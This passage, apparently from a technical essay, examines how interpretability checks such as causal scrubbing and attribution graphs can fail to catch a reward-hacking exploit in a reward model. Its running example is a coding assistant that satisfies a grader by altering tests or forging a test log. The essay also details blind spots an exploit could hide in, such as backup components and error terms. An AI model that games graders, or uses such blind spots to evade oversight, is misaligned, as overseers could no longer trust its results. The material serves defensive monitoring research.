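| Random trusted answers | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Constants learned on trusted answers (r = 0, b = 1.5) | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| Trusted or generated 900-line answers without the string | 0 | 3 |
| Copy of the new answer with an unrelated phrase changed | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the exploit with the string removed | – | 3 |
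| Unvetted 900-line answers with the string | −3 | 0 |

### Activations that never occur together

Even replacements from ordinary inputs can put a network in an abnormal state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case. Suppose a network's normal activations are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius r around zero. Both (r, 0) and (0, r) are normal, but combining the first number of one with the second number of the other gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and outside the circle. Every shape except a box aligned with the axes has some combination that falls outside it. The circuit check also keeps some activations and replaces others, so the same argument applies to the network's combined state.

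Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention in real models: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a second network, and swapping a learned direction. Each produced activations that differed from natural ones by more than natural activations differ from each other. None of the three was resampling ablation, so we can't tell from these results how large the effect is in a circuit check.

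Such a divergence is harmless if it doesn't affect later computations. Grant and colleagues call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. They construct a small network in which a score above zero means class A. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class B input raises its score from 0 to 0.5. All of this increase comes from a unit that is zero on every natural input of either class, so the higher score doesn't show that the intervention found what distinguishes the classes.

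In a circuit check, a hidden pathway can make an honest input look suspicious by lowering the scrubbed output, or let an exploit pass by restoring the high reward. Calibration on trusted inputs may not reveal either problem, because a replacement can be harmless in one context and change the output in another. Grant and colleagues show this in an extended version of their small network, where the same patched activation yields class A when a context value is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the patch, the context value could not produce class C until it reached 1. Such an effect might first appear on an unusual input, because the context is new.

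A developer of causal scrubbing at Redwood Research gave a similar warning when a reader proposed tests that should change a model's behaviour. The developer replied that such a test might take the model so far from its normal states that the test fails even though the hypothesis is correct for ordinary inputs.

One safeguard is to measure how far the patched activations are from natural ones. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. It flags a component if the distance exceeds a default threshold of 2, and classifies the divergence as "pernicious" if patching the component also changes the result by at least 10% of the original difference. The threshold of 2 looks too strict for components with many dimensions, because a natural activation made up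 of 64 normally distributed numbers typically has a distance of about √64 = 8, unless the library rescales it.

Distance at the patched component may also be the wrong thing to measure. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt and could be switched off to show which interventions depended on them. Liu and Chen tested whether distance could identify misleading interventions, meaning those that gave the expected answer through a planted pathway. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen misleading intervention scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with 0.5 being chance. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", distance to the nearest natural activation had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46, so the misleading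 interventions tended to be closer to natural activations than the legitimate ones. Mahalanobis distance gave inconsistent results.

Liu and Chen's alternative is to limit each neuron after the patched component to the range it has in natural runs with the same output, then measure how much of the answer's support disappears. This test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when a planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal ranges, but between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination of values was unnatural. A variant that also accounts for combinations did better in some of these models, but not reliably. Using the test to check a circuit is harder still, because an unusual input may push neurons outside their ordinary ranges before anyone patches anything.

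In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. Liu and Chen found more cases in Qwen2.5-7B when they trained an intervention to change the answer without using the direction that normally carries the relevant information. About 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended on abnormal activity. Optimised interventions often used such pathways when they were present, which is also a reason for caution about the learned constants in optimal ablation, a method Liu and Chen did not test. They patched one location at a time, while the circuit check replaces activations in most of the network, so the rates could be quite different.

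### Proofs that cover a range of inputs

A finite sample of source inputs can miss the one that would have changed the result. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use neural network verification, which proves statements about every input in a continuous region. They define two guarantees for a circuit C, with a tolerance δ.

A circuit is input-robust over a region Z if, with the complement fixed at activations α,

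‖f_C(z, α) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in Z

A circuit is patching-robust if, on each of a chosen set of inputs x,

‖f_C(x, α) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α that the complement can produce on inputs in Z

To prove either statement, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network. A verifier then bounds the difference between the two outputs. They did this for image models, where Z might contain every image within a small distance of a given one. The guarantees for circuits found with verification held throughout the region, while tiny changes to the input could make circuits from sampling-based methods disagree with the model.

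Patching robustness fits the circuit check more closely. If researchers could prove it for the new input over a region Z containing all acceptable sources, the result would no longer depend on which sources they drew, but they would still have to choose Z. In the coding example, if Z allows lengths from 100 to 200 lines, the honest 900-line answer fails for every δ below 8, because b can be as low as 1 while a is 9. The proof would correctly show that the mixture changes the output, but not that anything is wrong with the answer.

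Input robustness has a similar limit, because it covers the new input only if that input lies in Z. A region of slightly altered images does not contain an image of a different kind. Text is harder to cover because words are discrete, and a long contract is not a small change to a question about cooking. Verifiers also often use approximate bounds for efficiency, so a guarantee may hold even when the verifier fails to prove it.

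### Controls for a mismatch

Researchers can repeat the check with several sets of source inputs, chosen in advance. If the honest answer scores 7.5 with random trusted sources and 0 with trusted sources of the same length, the first score reflects a mismatch in length. A score that stays high with random, matched and generated sources is harder to explain by such a mismatch. If the high score disappears only with unvetted sources that closely resemble the new input, the result is ambiguous, because those sources might have either removed the mismatch or restored the exploit.

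Another control is to patch components that should not affect the behaviour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends this because a patched value may be incompatible with its new context. If patching these components changes the output as much as patching the ones being tested, the disruption is probably general. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes a similar comparison between two neighbouring positions in the text that Google's Gemma 3 processes. Activations at both positions had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the clean ones, but patching one recovered 24.3% of the model's stated confidence and patching the other recovered −1.4%. General disruption would not explain this difference, but a hidden pathway might. The high similarity does not rule one out, because distance identified hidden pathways poorly in Liu and Chen's experiments.

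The most direct control is to run the same check on benign inputs that are unusual in the same way. In the example, with random trusted sources, every honest 900-line answer scores 7.5 and the exploit scores 10.5. The difference of 3 is exactly the bonus from the string, even though the sources are badly matched. Subtraction recovers the bonus exactly only because the reward is a sum, but comparing ranks also works for other networks. If the new input scores higher than each of 19 benign unusual inputs, its conformal p-value is 0.05.

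Someone has to find or write these inputs and confirm that they are benign. Researchers can then also use some of them as matched source inputs, as long as they don't use the same ones for calibration.

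## How can a wrong hypothesis pass the check?

A wrong hypothesis can have a low unexplained output if it allows the same replacements as the correct one, or if it allows replacements whose effects offset each other. They can do so in an average over many inputs, as in the XOR example, or within a single input.

### Features that always occur together

Suppose an automatic grader runs tests on a coding assistant's answers. The network outputs a reward of 3 if an answer passes the tests and 0 if it fails. On every trusted input, the answer passed exactly when the assistant had done the task. Researchers hypothesise that a component of the network computes "task done", but it actually computes "tests passed".

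On the trusted inputs, any two answers that agree on whether the task is done also agree on whether the grader is satisfied. Causal scrubbing therefore allows the same swaps under both labels and gives them the same score.

A new answer then satisfies the grader by altering the tests instead of doing the task. If the hypothesis only lists the parts of the circuit, the exploit passes the check, as the forged test log did earlier. If the hypothesis includes the label "task done", researchers have to decide which trusted inputs match the new answer. If they know the assistant did not do the task, they use activations from failed answers. The reward falls to 0 and the unexplained output is 3, but they have already discovered the exploit. If they rely on the grader, they use activations from successful answers, and the exploit passes.

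A wrong hypothesis can pass even if doing the task and satisfying the grader are not perfectly correlated. Suppose that among 1,000 trusted inputs, the assistant did the task and satisfied the grader on 495, did neither on 495, and fooled the grader without doing the task on 10. Under the label "task done", scrubbing can swap activations among the 505 inputs where the assistant did not do the task. This lowers the average reward on the ten exploits from 3 to about 0.06 and raises it from 0 to about 0.06 on the other 495 failures, so the average over all 1,000 inputs does not change. Researchers can spot the ten exploits by scoring each input separately, but only if someone has recorded that the assistant did not do the task on them.

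### Different algorithms with the same results

Two algorithms are extensionally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output on every input in the set. Suppose a component should return the largest number in a list but returns the last one. If every trusted list is in ascending order, the two rules are extensionally equivalent on the trusted lists. On the list 2, 9, 4, the component returns 4 instead of 9. A hypothesis that lists this component without saying what it computes would still leave no output unexplained, because the component processes the new list in its usual way.

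Two algorithms can go through different steps and still produce the same output on every possible input, as two methods of sorting a list can. If a hypothesis treats the whole calculation as one node, causal scrubbing cannot show which algorithm the network uses. Researchers can test which one it uses by adding the intermediate steps to the hypothesis as separate nodes.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations that fit an XOR network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, consistent with the neurons' activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 such interpretations.

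Researchers started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could implement each algorithm's steps. Interchange interventions confirmed 159 ways of matching the algorithms to the network, with perfect matches for both algorithms.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, but the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates. These networks are far simpler than language models. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem of multiple interpretations might disappear in larger models, but argue that someone would have to show why.

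They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If researchers only want to predict or control a network's behaviour, several explanations may serve equally well. In a circuit check, multiple possible circuits are harmless as long as they all give the same result on the new input.

### Several circuits for one task

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found very different circuits for the same task in GPT-2. They first searched for a small set of connections that would let the model predict the right name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, with all other connections set to zero. They then repeated the search with a penalty for using any connection from the first circuit.

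The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each about 4% of the model's total. Both favoured the right name on every prompt. They shared only 96 connections, a Jaccard similarity of 4.1%. On eight other tasks, the similarity between two such circuits ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate. After 20 searches on the name task, 7,382 connections had appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 had appeared in every circuit.

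The circuits shared about twice as many connections as expected by chance, since two random sets of 1,158 and 1,289 connections would share only about 46. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe these overlaps as close to chance. Low overlap is also weak evidence of different mechanisms. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task, circuits shared fewer than half of their connections even though the model seemed to perform the same computation.

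The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how much of the output they have to reproduce. When Chen and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find circuits that chose the right name, the two least similar circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match all of the model's output probabilities, the lowest overlap was 34%.

Chen and colleagues argue that the alternative circuits are active during normal operation, not merely backups, but one of their own results is a reason for caution. They found a circuit with only three connections, running from the input through the first MLP layer and a single attention head to the output, that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. *Interpretability in the Wild* had found that this head works against the right answer in the intact model by lowering the logit of whichever name it attends to.

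A likely explanation is that the three-connection circuit leaves out the connections that direct the head's attention. The head then attends to all words about equally, and it lowers John's logit more because John occurs twice and Mary once. If so, the circuit gets the right answer because the head works differently than it does in the intact model.

The circuit check could mislead if an exploit uses connections that belong to one circuit but not to another. Only the first circuit would then reproduce the high reward. Testing several circuits, as with the circuits of increasing size earlier, would reveal this difference.

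### Components that suppress the behaviour

A network may use a rule of thumb that does not always apply, along with components that counteract it. In GPT-2, some attention heads copy a name to the output, while two others, called negative name mover heads, lower that name's logit. *Interpretability in the Wild* suggests that the negative heads might make the model less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

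Leaving out components that suppress the output can make an incomplete circuit look complete. Suppose a rule of thumb contributes 3 to the output on trusted inputs, a second mechanism contributes 1, and a suppressor removes a quarter of their total. The output is 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. A circuit that contains only the rule of thumb also gives 3, if the replacement activations contribute nothing on average, because the effects of the omitted mechanism and the suppressor cancel exactly.

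On a new input, the second mechanism contributes 3 instead of 1. The suppressor now removes 1.5, so the output is 3 + 3 − 1.5 = 4.5. The circuit still gives 3, which leaves 1.5 unexplained, half of what the missing mechanism contributed.

Similarly, in GPT-2, a circuit that left out known parts of the mechanism had a better faithfulness score than the researchers' full circuit. The intact model favoured the right name by an average logit difference of 3.56. The full circuit, which included the negative heads, fell 0.46 short of this, while a simpler circuit without the negative heads or any backup heads came within 0.1.

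### Correlated terms drawn separately

Replacing correlated activations separately can improve a network's performance. Suppose a network estimates a number, and two components each add an error of 1 or −1, always with the same sign. The total error is then 2 or −2, so the squared error is always 4. If the replacements for the two components come from different inputs, the errors cancel half the time, and the average squared error falls to 2. A wrong hypothesis could then omit a useful component whose removal adds 2 to the squared error, and the average loss would not change.

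This follows from the usual formula for the variance of a sum:

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y)

Drawing X and Y separately removes the last term, which is positive when X and Y tend to err in the same direction. Redwood Research gives the example of interference between features that share neurons.

The circuit check takes all of the complement's activations from one source input, so it preserves correlations within the complement. But it still breaks the correlation between two components if one is in the circuit and the other is in the complement. With the circuit's error fixed at 1, resampling the other component gives a total error of 2 or 0, and the average squared error again falls from 4 to 2. If the complement also contains an exploit that had lowered the squared error by 2, resampling removes the exploit and raises the squared error back to 4, so the unexplained loss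 is zero.

Separate draws do not change the average when the score is based on the output itself and the terms add up, but they can if a later component responds only to large totals. In the example, a component that activates when the sum of the errors exceeds 1 would activate half the time with joint draws and a quarter of the time with separate draws.

### Backup components

*Interpretability in the Wild* reports that removing all three of the heads that normally copy the right name reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over. The paper selected eight of these backup heads. Before the removal, four of them resembled the original heads, while two attended equally to both names.

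*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports similar compensation between whole attention layers when a language model recalls facts. Resampling does not entirely avoid this problem, although the earlier example of a backup that activates only when the main component outputs zero suggested that it might. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found partial, noisy compensation after resampling ablation of single attention heads in several models.

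Backup components can mislead researchers during both the search for a circuit and the check. Suppose a network has a main component that detects completed tasks and a backup that takes over when the main one fails. Removing the main component barely changes the reward, so a search may leave it out of the circuit and keep the backup. On a new input, a forged test log makes the main component signal success. The check replaces this component's activation, but the backup responds to the same forged log and restores the reward. The unexplained output is therefore near zero, and researchers wrongly conclude that the main component played no part.

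Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components do not switch on after an ablation. They already oppose the main component in the intact network, and removing the main component also removes what they were opposing. Ahmad and colleagues tested this in four language models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal λ in these neurons from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it no longer distinguished true from false, to −1, its value on the opposite statement. They then measured how much each of 81 later neurons and other small units contributed to the right answer, and fitted

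E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the signal, and γ is how strongly the unit responds to the signal. If own is 0 and γ is −1, the unit lowers support for the right answer by 1 in the intact model, contributes nothing when the signal is removed, and raises support by 1 when the signal is reversed. The unit follows the same rule in all three cases, even though it appears to compensate when the signal is removed or reversed.

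This law fitted 68 of the 81 units, and of those 68, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. In GPT-2, seven of the ten name-task heads that the method could reach also followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal. If this account is right, suppressors and backups are often the same components, and the source input determines how much compensation occurs under resampling because it sets λ. In the four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues studied only one task and only the word that gives the verdict, so it is unclear how general the law is.

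### Letting an adversary refine the hypothesis

Redwood Research proposes having an adversary try to refine a hypothesis in whatever way changes the scrubbed behaviour most. The adversary can point out a relationship between activations that the hypothesis ignored, and the replacements must then preserve that relationship as well as satisfy the original hypothesis. Researchers repeat the test for each refinement and use the worst result. A good hypothesis should give about the same result whatever the adversary adds.

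In the suppressor example, the circuit with only the rule of thumb gives 3 on trusted inputs. The adversary adds the suppressor, which now receives its usual information about the rule of thumb and removes a quarter of the output. The scrubbed output falls to 2.25, which exposes the gap. Researchers then have to add the second mechanism to bring the output back to 3. In the example with two correlated errors, the adversary requires both replacements to come from the same input, and the average squared error rises from 2 back to 4.

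A refinement only forbids replacements that the original hypothesis allowed. If every combination of those replacements leaves the output unchanged, forbidding some of them cannot reveal anything. An adversary can therefore expose suppressors and separately drawn terms, whose effects had offset each other, but cannot distinguish features that always agree on the data. For example, requiring inputs to match on "grader satisfied" as well as "task done" rules out no swaps, because every pair that matches on "task done" already matches on "grader satisfied". The same is true of "largest number" and "last number" on ascending lists.

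Backup components are a mixed case. If the backup replaces the main component perfectly, adding the main component to the hypothesis changes nothing. If it compensates only partly, the output changes by the remaining amount, which may be small. *Interpretability in the Wild* describes a more suitable test, called completeness. Researchers remove the same set of components K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compare the average results:

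|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Removing the backup from the circuit ruins the circuit's performance, because the circuit lacks the main component. Removing the backup from the whole model does little harm. The difference shows that the circuit is incomplete.

The result depends heavily on the choice of K, the set of components removed. For the full GPT-2 circuit, removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads produced only small differences. But when a search added components to K one by one to increase the difference, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The resulting sets usually had no obvious interpretation, so the search showed that the circuit was incomplete but not what was missing.

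Two hypotheses may also rewrite the network's calculation as incompatible graphs, and in 2022 no general method existed for combining such hypotheses. An adversary might therefore know of a relevant mechanism but be unable to add it to the hypothesis under test.

### Inputs that separate the features

To find out which of two features a network uses, researchers need inputs on which the features differ. In the grader example, there are two kinds:

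| Test input | Task done | Grader satisfied | Reward if the network tracks the task | Reward if it tracks the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer that the grader wrongly rejects | Yes | No | 3 | 0 |
| Known exploit | No | Yes | 0 | 3 |

Correct answers that the grader rejects are safer to collect than exploits, because nobody has to invent one. Once developers confirm that these answers are correct, they can add them to the trusted inputs. Accepted and rejected answers can then be swapped because both are labeled "task done", and these swaps change the reward if the component tracks whether the grader accepts the answer. Known exploits are useful for testing the hypothesis, but not as source inputs.

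*Interpretability in the Wild* used this method on GPT-2. In the ordinary sentences, only the giver's name occurs twice, so the model could be avoiding either the giver's name or the repeated name. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model then wrongly favoured the giver, John, on 23.4% of prompts, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the share was 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. The model evidently relies at least partly on which name is repeated.

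The heads that detect repetition mainly pass on the position where John's name first appeared, rather than the name itself. The two normally go together, but patching can separate them. Patching in activations from sentences with a different position caused at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that came from disrupting the later heads that use this information. Changing the name but keeping the position caused less than 8% of that drop.

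Developers can separate only the features they think of. Even after they rule out "grader satisfied", the component might compute "the answer looks correct to a human reviewer", which could also coincide with "task done" on every trusted input. They would need other inputs to separate this feature from "task done".

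## Can an unintended mechanism hide in what the circuit leaves out?

An unintended mechanism can lie outside the circuit and almost never matter on trusted inputs. It can also work through the circuit's own components, in a part of their activations that the explanation doesn't cover. Resampling can expose the mechanism in either place, but only if researchers replace the right activations and score the new input by itself. A good average score over a dataset is almost no evidence that such a mechanism is absent.

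### Rare mechanisms in a dataset average

Suppose a mechanism is active on 1 in 100,000 trusted inputs and lowers the loss by 10 nats on each of them. (A nat is the unit of loss when researchers use natural logarithms. A drop of 10 nats means that the right answer becomes about 22,000 times as probable.) If the circuit omits this mechanism, the average loss rises by

10 / 100,000 = 0.0001 nats

In the earlier example of loss recovered, the intact network had a loss of 0.2 and shuffling raised it to 2.2. Leaving the mechanism out of the circuit in that example would lower the score from 100% to 99.995%.

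Researchers would probably not detect this drop. A test set of 10,000 inputs has about a 10% chance of containing one that activates the mechanism, and raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 inputs. Even then, ordinary differences between the circuit and the network would obscure the drop. If those differences have a standard deviation of 1 nat, the standard error of the average over 300,000 inputs is about 0.002 nats, or 18 times the size of the drop.

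When the output is a reward and the mechanism simply adds to it, the average stays the same, as with the ten answers that fooled the grader. The change would be visible only in individual scores.

### When resampling the complement exposes the mechanism

The mechanism's rarity helps the researchers when a new input activates it. If they draw 25 source inputs at random from the trusted ones, the chance that any of these also activates the mechanism is about 0.025%. The replacements therefore almost certainly remove the mechanism, and the loss on the new input rises by 10 nats.

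Researchers can lose this advantage if they match the source inputs to the new input on a feature that triggers the mechanism, such as a rare file format. The replacements may then restore the mechanism.

The mechanism's effect may also be smaller than the circuit's ordinary errors. If those errors raise the threshold for flagging an input above 10 nats, the check will miss the mechanism.

Averaging can reveal a mechanism that has a small effect on many new inputs. A mechanism that adds 0.5 to each of 1,000 rewards might pass every individual check. But if the unexplained part of the output averages zero on trusted inputs, with a standard deviation of 2, its average over 1,000 inputs has a standard error of only 0.06, so a shift of 0.5 would be obvious.

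Resampling the complement cannot expose a mechanism that affects the output only through the circuit, as with the forged test log. A component's activation in a language model is typically hundreds or thousands of numbers. If the component is in the circuit, the basic check leaves all of them in place, even if the hypothesis explains only a few. To test the rest, researchers have to split the activation into the part the hypothesis explains and the remainder.

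### Reconstruction error

Causal scrubbing allows researchers to write an activation h as

h = φ(x) + e, where e = h − φ(x)

φ(x) is the activation the explanation predicts on input x, and e is the remainder, or reconstruction error. They add up to the original activation on every input, so splitting it this way does not change what the network computes. Researchers can then test the hypothesis that only φ(x) matters by replacing e with the remainder from another input. If the prediction is poor, e contains information the network needs, and replacing it damages the output.

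Redwood Research treats neurons that represent several features in the same way. It rewrites the calculation with a separate term for each feature and an error term for the interference between them. Resampling the error term roughly preserves the average effect of interference, but no longer matches each error to the input that produced it. This works only if the error is unstructured. If the network compensates for the interference, the hypothesis has to include that compensation too.

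Researchers can also train a second network to find the explained part. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h = x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + … + x_D d_D + e

Each direction d is called a feature, and each x is its strength on the current input, which is zero for most features. Training makes the error e small while keeping the number of active features low, in the hope that each feature will correspond to a concept people can understand. A transcoder uses the same kind of features to predict a layer's output from its input, so it replaces the layer's calculation as well as describing the result.

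Both methods leave an error. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained transcoders on two of Anthropic's language models. The normalised error was about 11.5% for an 18-layer research model, using 10 million features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. They replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with these transcoders and tested the new model on prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same most likely next token on half of these prompts.

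To study a particular prompt, researchers add the missing error back at each layer and token position. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position reads from the others, and the factors that rescale activations. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this match holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it.

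The exact match is therefore not evidence that the features explain the output. If an exploit works through something that no feature represents, its effect is in the error terms, which researchers copy from the intact model. A circuit check on a local replacement model would have to resample these terms along with everything else outside the circuit, because they would otherwise carry information about the new input to the output.

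An attribution graph shows how the features in a local replacement model affect one another and the output. Each error term appears as an error node, with arrows leading out but none leading in, so researchers cannot trace the calculation back past it. In the graph for an obfuscated malware request, almost all the nodes at the disguised words were error nodes. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused the request, but Ameisen and colleagues could not determine what activated the features related to refusal. They find this unsurprising because the prompt looks so unlike normal text, but a circuit check has to work on unusual inputs like this one. The example also shows that a model can behave well even when the graph leaves much of its computation unexplained.

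Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. To calculate them, researchers take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the share of influence from the input to the output that passes only through features. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the completeness score, which gives partial credit, as the share of each node's incoming edges that do not come from error nodes, averaged across nodes with more weight on those that influence the output more.

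Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node, and the feature gets 70% from the prompt and 30% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The completeness score gives the output a weight of 1 and the feature a weight of 0.8, so it is (1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.7) / 1.8, or about 0.76.

The table gives values that Ameisen and colleagues report for representative graphs of one prompt, and approximate values from *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders.

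| Model | Transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model (2025) | Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 18-layer research model (2025) | Separate for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B (2026) | Cross-layer | 0.95 | 0.8 |

The first two rows have nearly the same completeness but very different replacement scores, probably because their paths differ in length. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones. If each step keeps a share equal to the completeness score, the replacement scores should be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40, close to the reported values. The 2026 scores are higher, but they come from different models and prompts, so the increase does not measure progress on the same test.

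At a replacement score of 0.8, a fifth of the influence still passes through or starts at an error node. The score doesn't show whether that fifth is ordinary computation or an exploit. Because it uses absolute values, it also doesn't show whether an error node raised or lowered the reward.

Scores also depend on the kind of input. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* found that both scores increased with conversation length in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Researchers who use a low score as a warning should therefore compare a new input with trusted inputs of similar length. The best-scoring features in that experiment had a slightly larger reconstruction error than one of the alternatives, so a smaller error does not guarantee a more complete graph.

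A graph can also score well and still omit a mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose "B" because of a feature for text following "(b)". The graph did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that depended on what the attention heads attended to. Attention patterns are frozen and are not part of the features or the error nodes, so the scores don't account for them. An exploit that redirects attention could go undetected for the same reason. The graphs also normally show only active features, so they can miss a mechanism that works by switching a feature off.

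People usually read a much smaller version of the full attribution graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the default settings kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70 when the removed nodes were counted as errors. Keeping 236 nodes raised it to 0.87. Anyone using attribution graphs to verify a model's reasoning therefore has to allow for what the simplification removed as well as for the errors already in the full graph.

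### Structure in the error

Marks and colleagues found circuits made of sparse autoencoder features for subject–verb agreement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports that the model broke down when they removed the errors in the running total that components read from and add to. Removing these errors should have done little harm if they were only noise.

*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a preliminary study from an AI Safety Camp project, found the same in Gemma-2 2B. The prompts were phrases like "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb has to agree with "girls". Removing the errors destroyed performance, but restoring a small group of features in the middle-to-late layers fully recovered it. In the published circuit, the most important error node was at layer 17 and fed directly into a "plural subject" feature at layer 18.

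One possible explanation is that the errors contain features that form over several layers, which a dictionary trained on a single layer may not recognise. Another is that they contain logical combinations of simpler features. The project tested the second explanation with linear probes (simple classifiers trained on activations), but the results were inconclusive. Either way, part of the error contributes to ordinary behaviour, so replacing it can change the output on harmless inputs. The threshold has to allow for such changes, so an exploit with a similar effect could pass.

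Researchers call the unexplained remainder "dark matter". In 2024, Engels and colleagues investigated how much of it is linear structure that the dictionary failed to learn. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, they fitted the unexplained share of the variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B with

0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317)

where D is the number of features in the dictionary. On this curve, 16,000 features leave about 31% unexplained and a million leave about 22%. Even an unlimited dictionary would leave 18.6%, although this figure is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested and could be different for another method. Engels and colleagues proposed that activations contain a dense component, which a sum of a few features cannot capture.

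*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) applied the same analysis to sparse autoencoders trained only on clinical text. Their reconstruction errors were smaller than those of general-purpose autoencoders, and a linear function of the activation predicted less of the error. General-purpose autoencoders therefore seem to leave out some ordinary structure that specialised ones can learn. The remaining error isn't necessarily noise, because a nonlinear mechanism would also be hard to predict with a linear function.

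Rare features are especially likely to end up in the error. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a simulation in which Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. Two types of sparse autoencoder explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, almost all of them among the most common. If real networks behave similarly, a mechanism active on 1 in 100,000 inputs may well have no feature of its own.

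The dictionary may also contain the right direction, but that direction may be inactive when the feature is present. In another simulation in the survey, Bal compared 22 known features with the closest directions in a dictionary. In a well-trained dictionary, two of these directions were inactive whenever the real feature was present. In a degraded dictionary, up to 17 were.

Whether the errors are structured also affects how they add up. Suppose 100 error terms each change the output by 0.1. If their signs are random and independent, the standard deviation of the total change is 0.1 × √100 = 1. If they all have the same sign, the total change is 10.

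*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proves lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers. It identifies the accumulation of structureless errors as a major obstacle, because a short proof can't bound these errors tightly without a pattern to use. Assuming that the errors are independent noise would give a tighter estimate, but the result would no longer be a proof, and it would be least reliable on an exploit that makes the errors line up.

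### Tests on the remainder

A component with only three numbers in its activation is enough to compare the possible tests. Call the numbers t, u and v, and let the reward be

reward = 0.3t + 10v

On trusted inputs, t is 10 if the assistant completed the task and 0 if it did not, u is −1 or 1, and v is −0.05, 0 or 0.05. Each number's possible values are equally likely, and the three numbers vary independently. The explanation covers only t, which accounts for 96% of the variance, while v accounts for less than 0.01%.

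An exploit does not complete the task but raises v to 0.3, so it earns a reward of 3, the same as a normal answer. A third answer is harmless but has an unusual value of u, which does not affect the reward.

| Answer | t, u, v | Reward | Unexplained output with only the remainder resampled | Average reward with only the remainder held | Size of remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10, 1, 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
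| Exploit | 0, 0.95, 0.3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| Harmless but unusual | 10, 4, 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

Researchers resample only the remainder by keeping t from the new answer and taking u and v from a trusted one. This measures how much of the reward depended on the unexplained part, and here it identifies the exploit. In a real network, the same information may appear in the errors of several components, so researchers must replace those errors together. The test would still miss a forged log that raised t to 10, because t belongs to the explained part.

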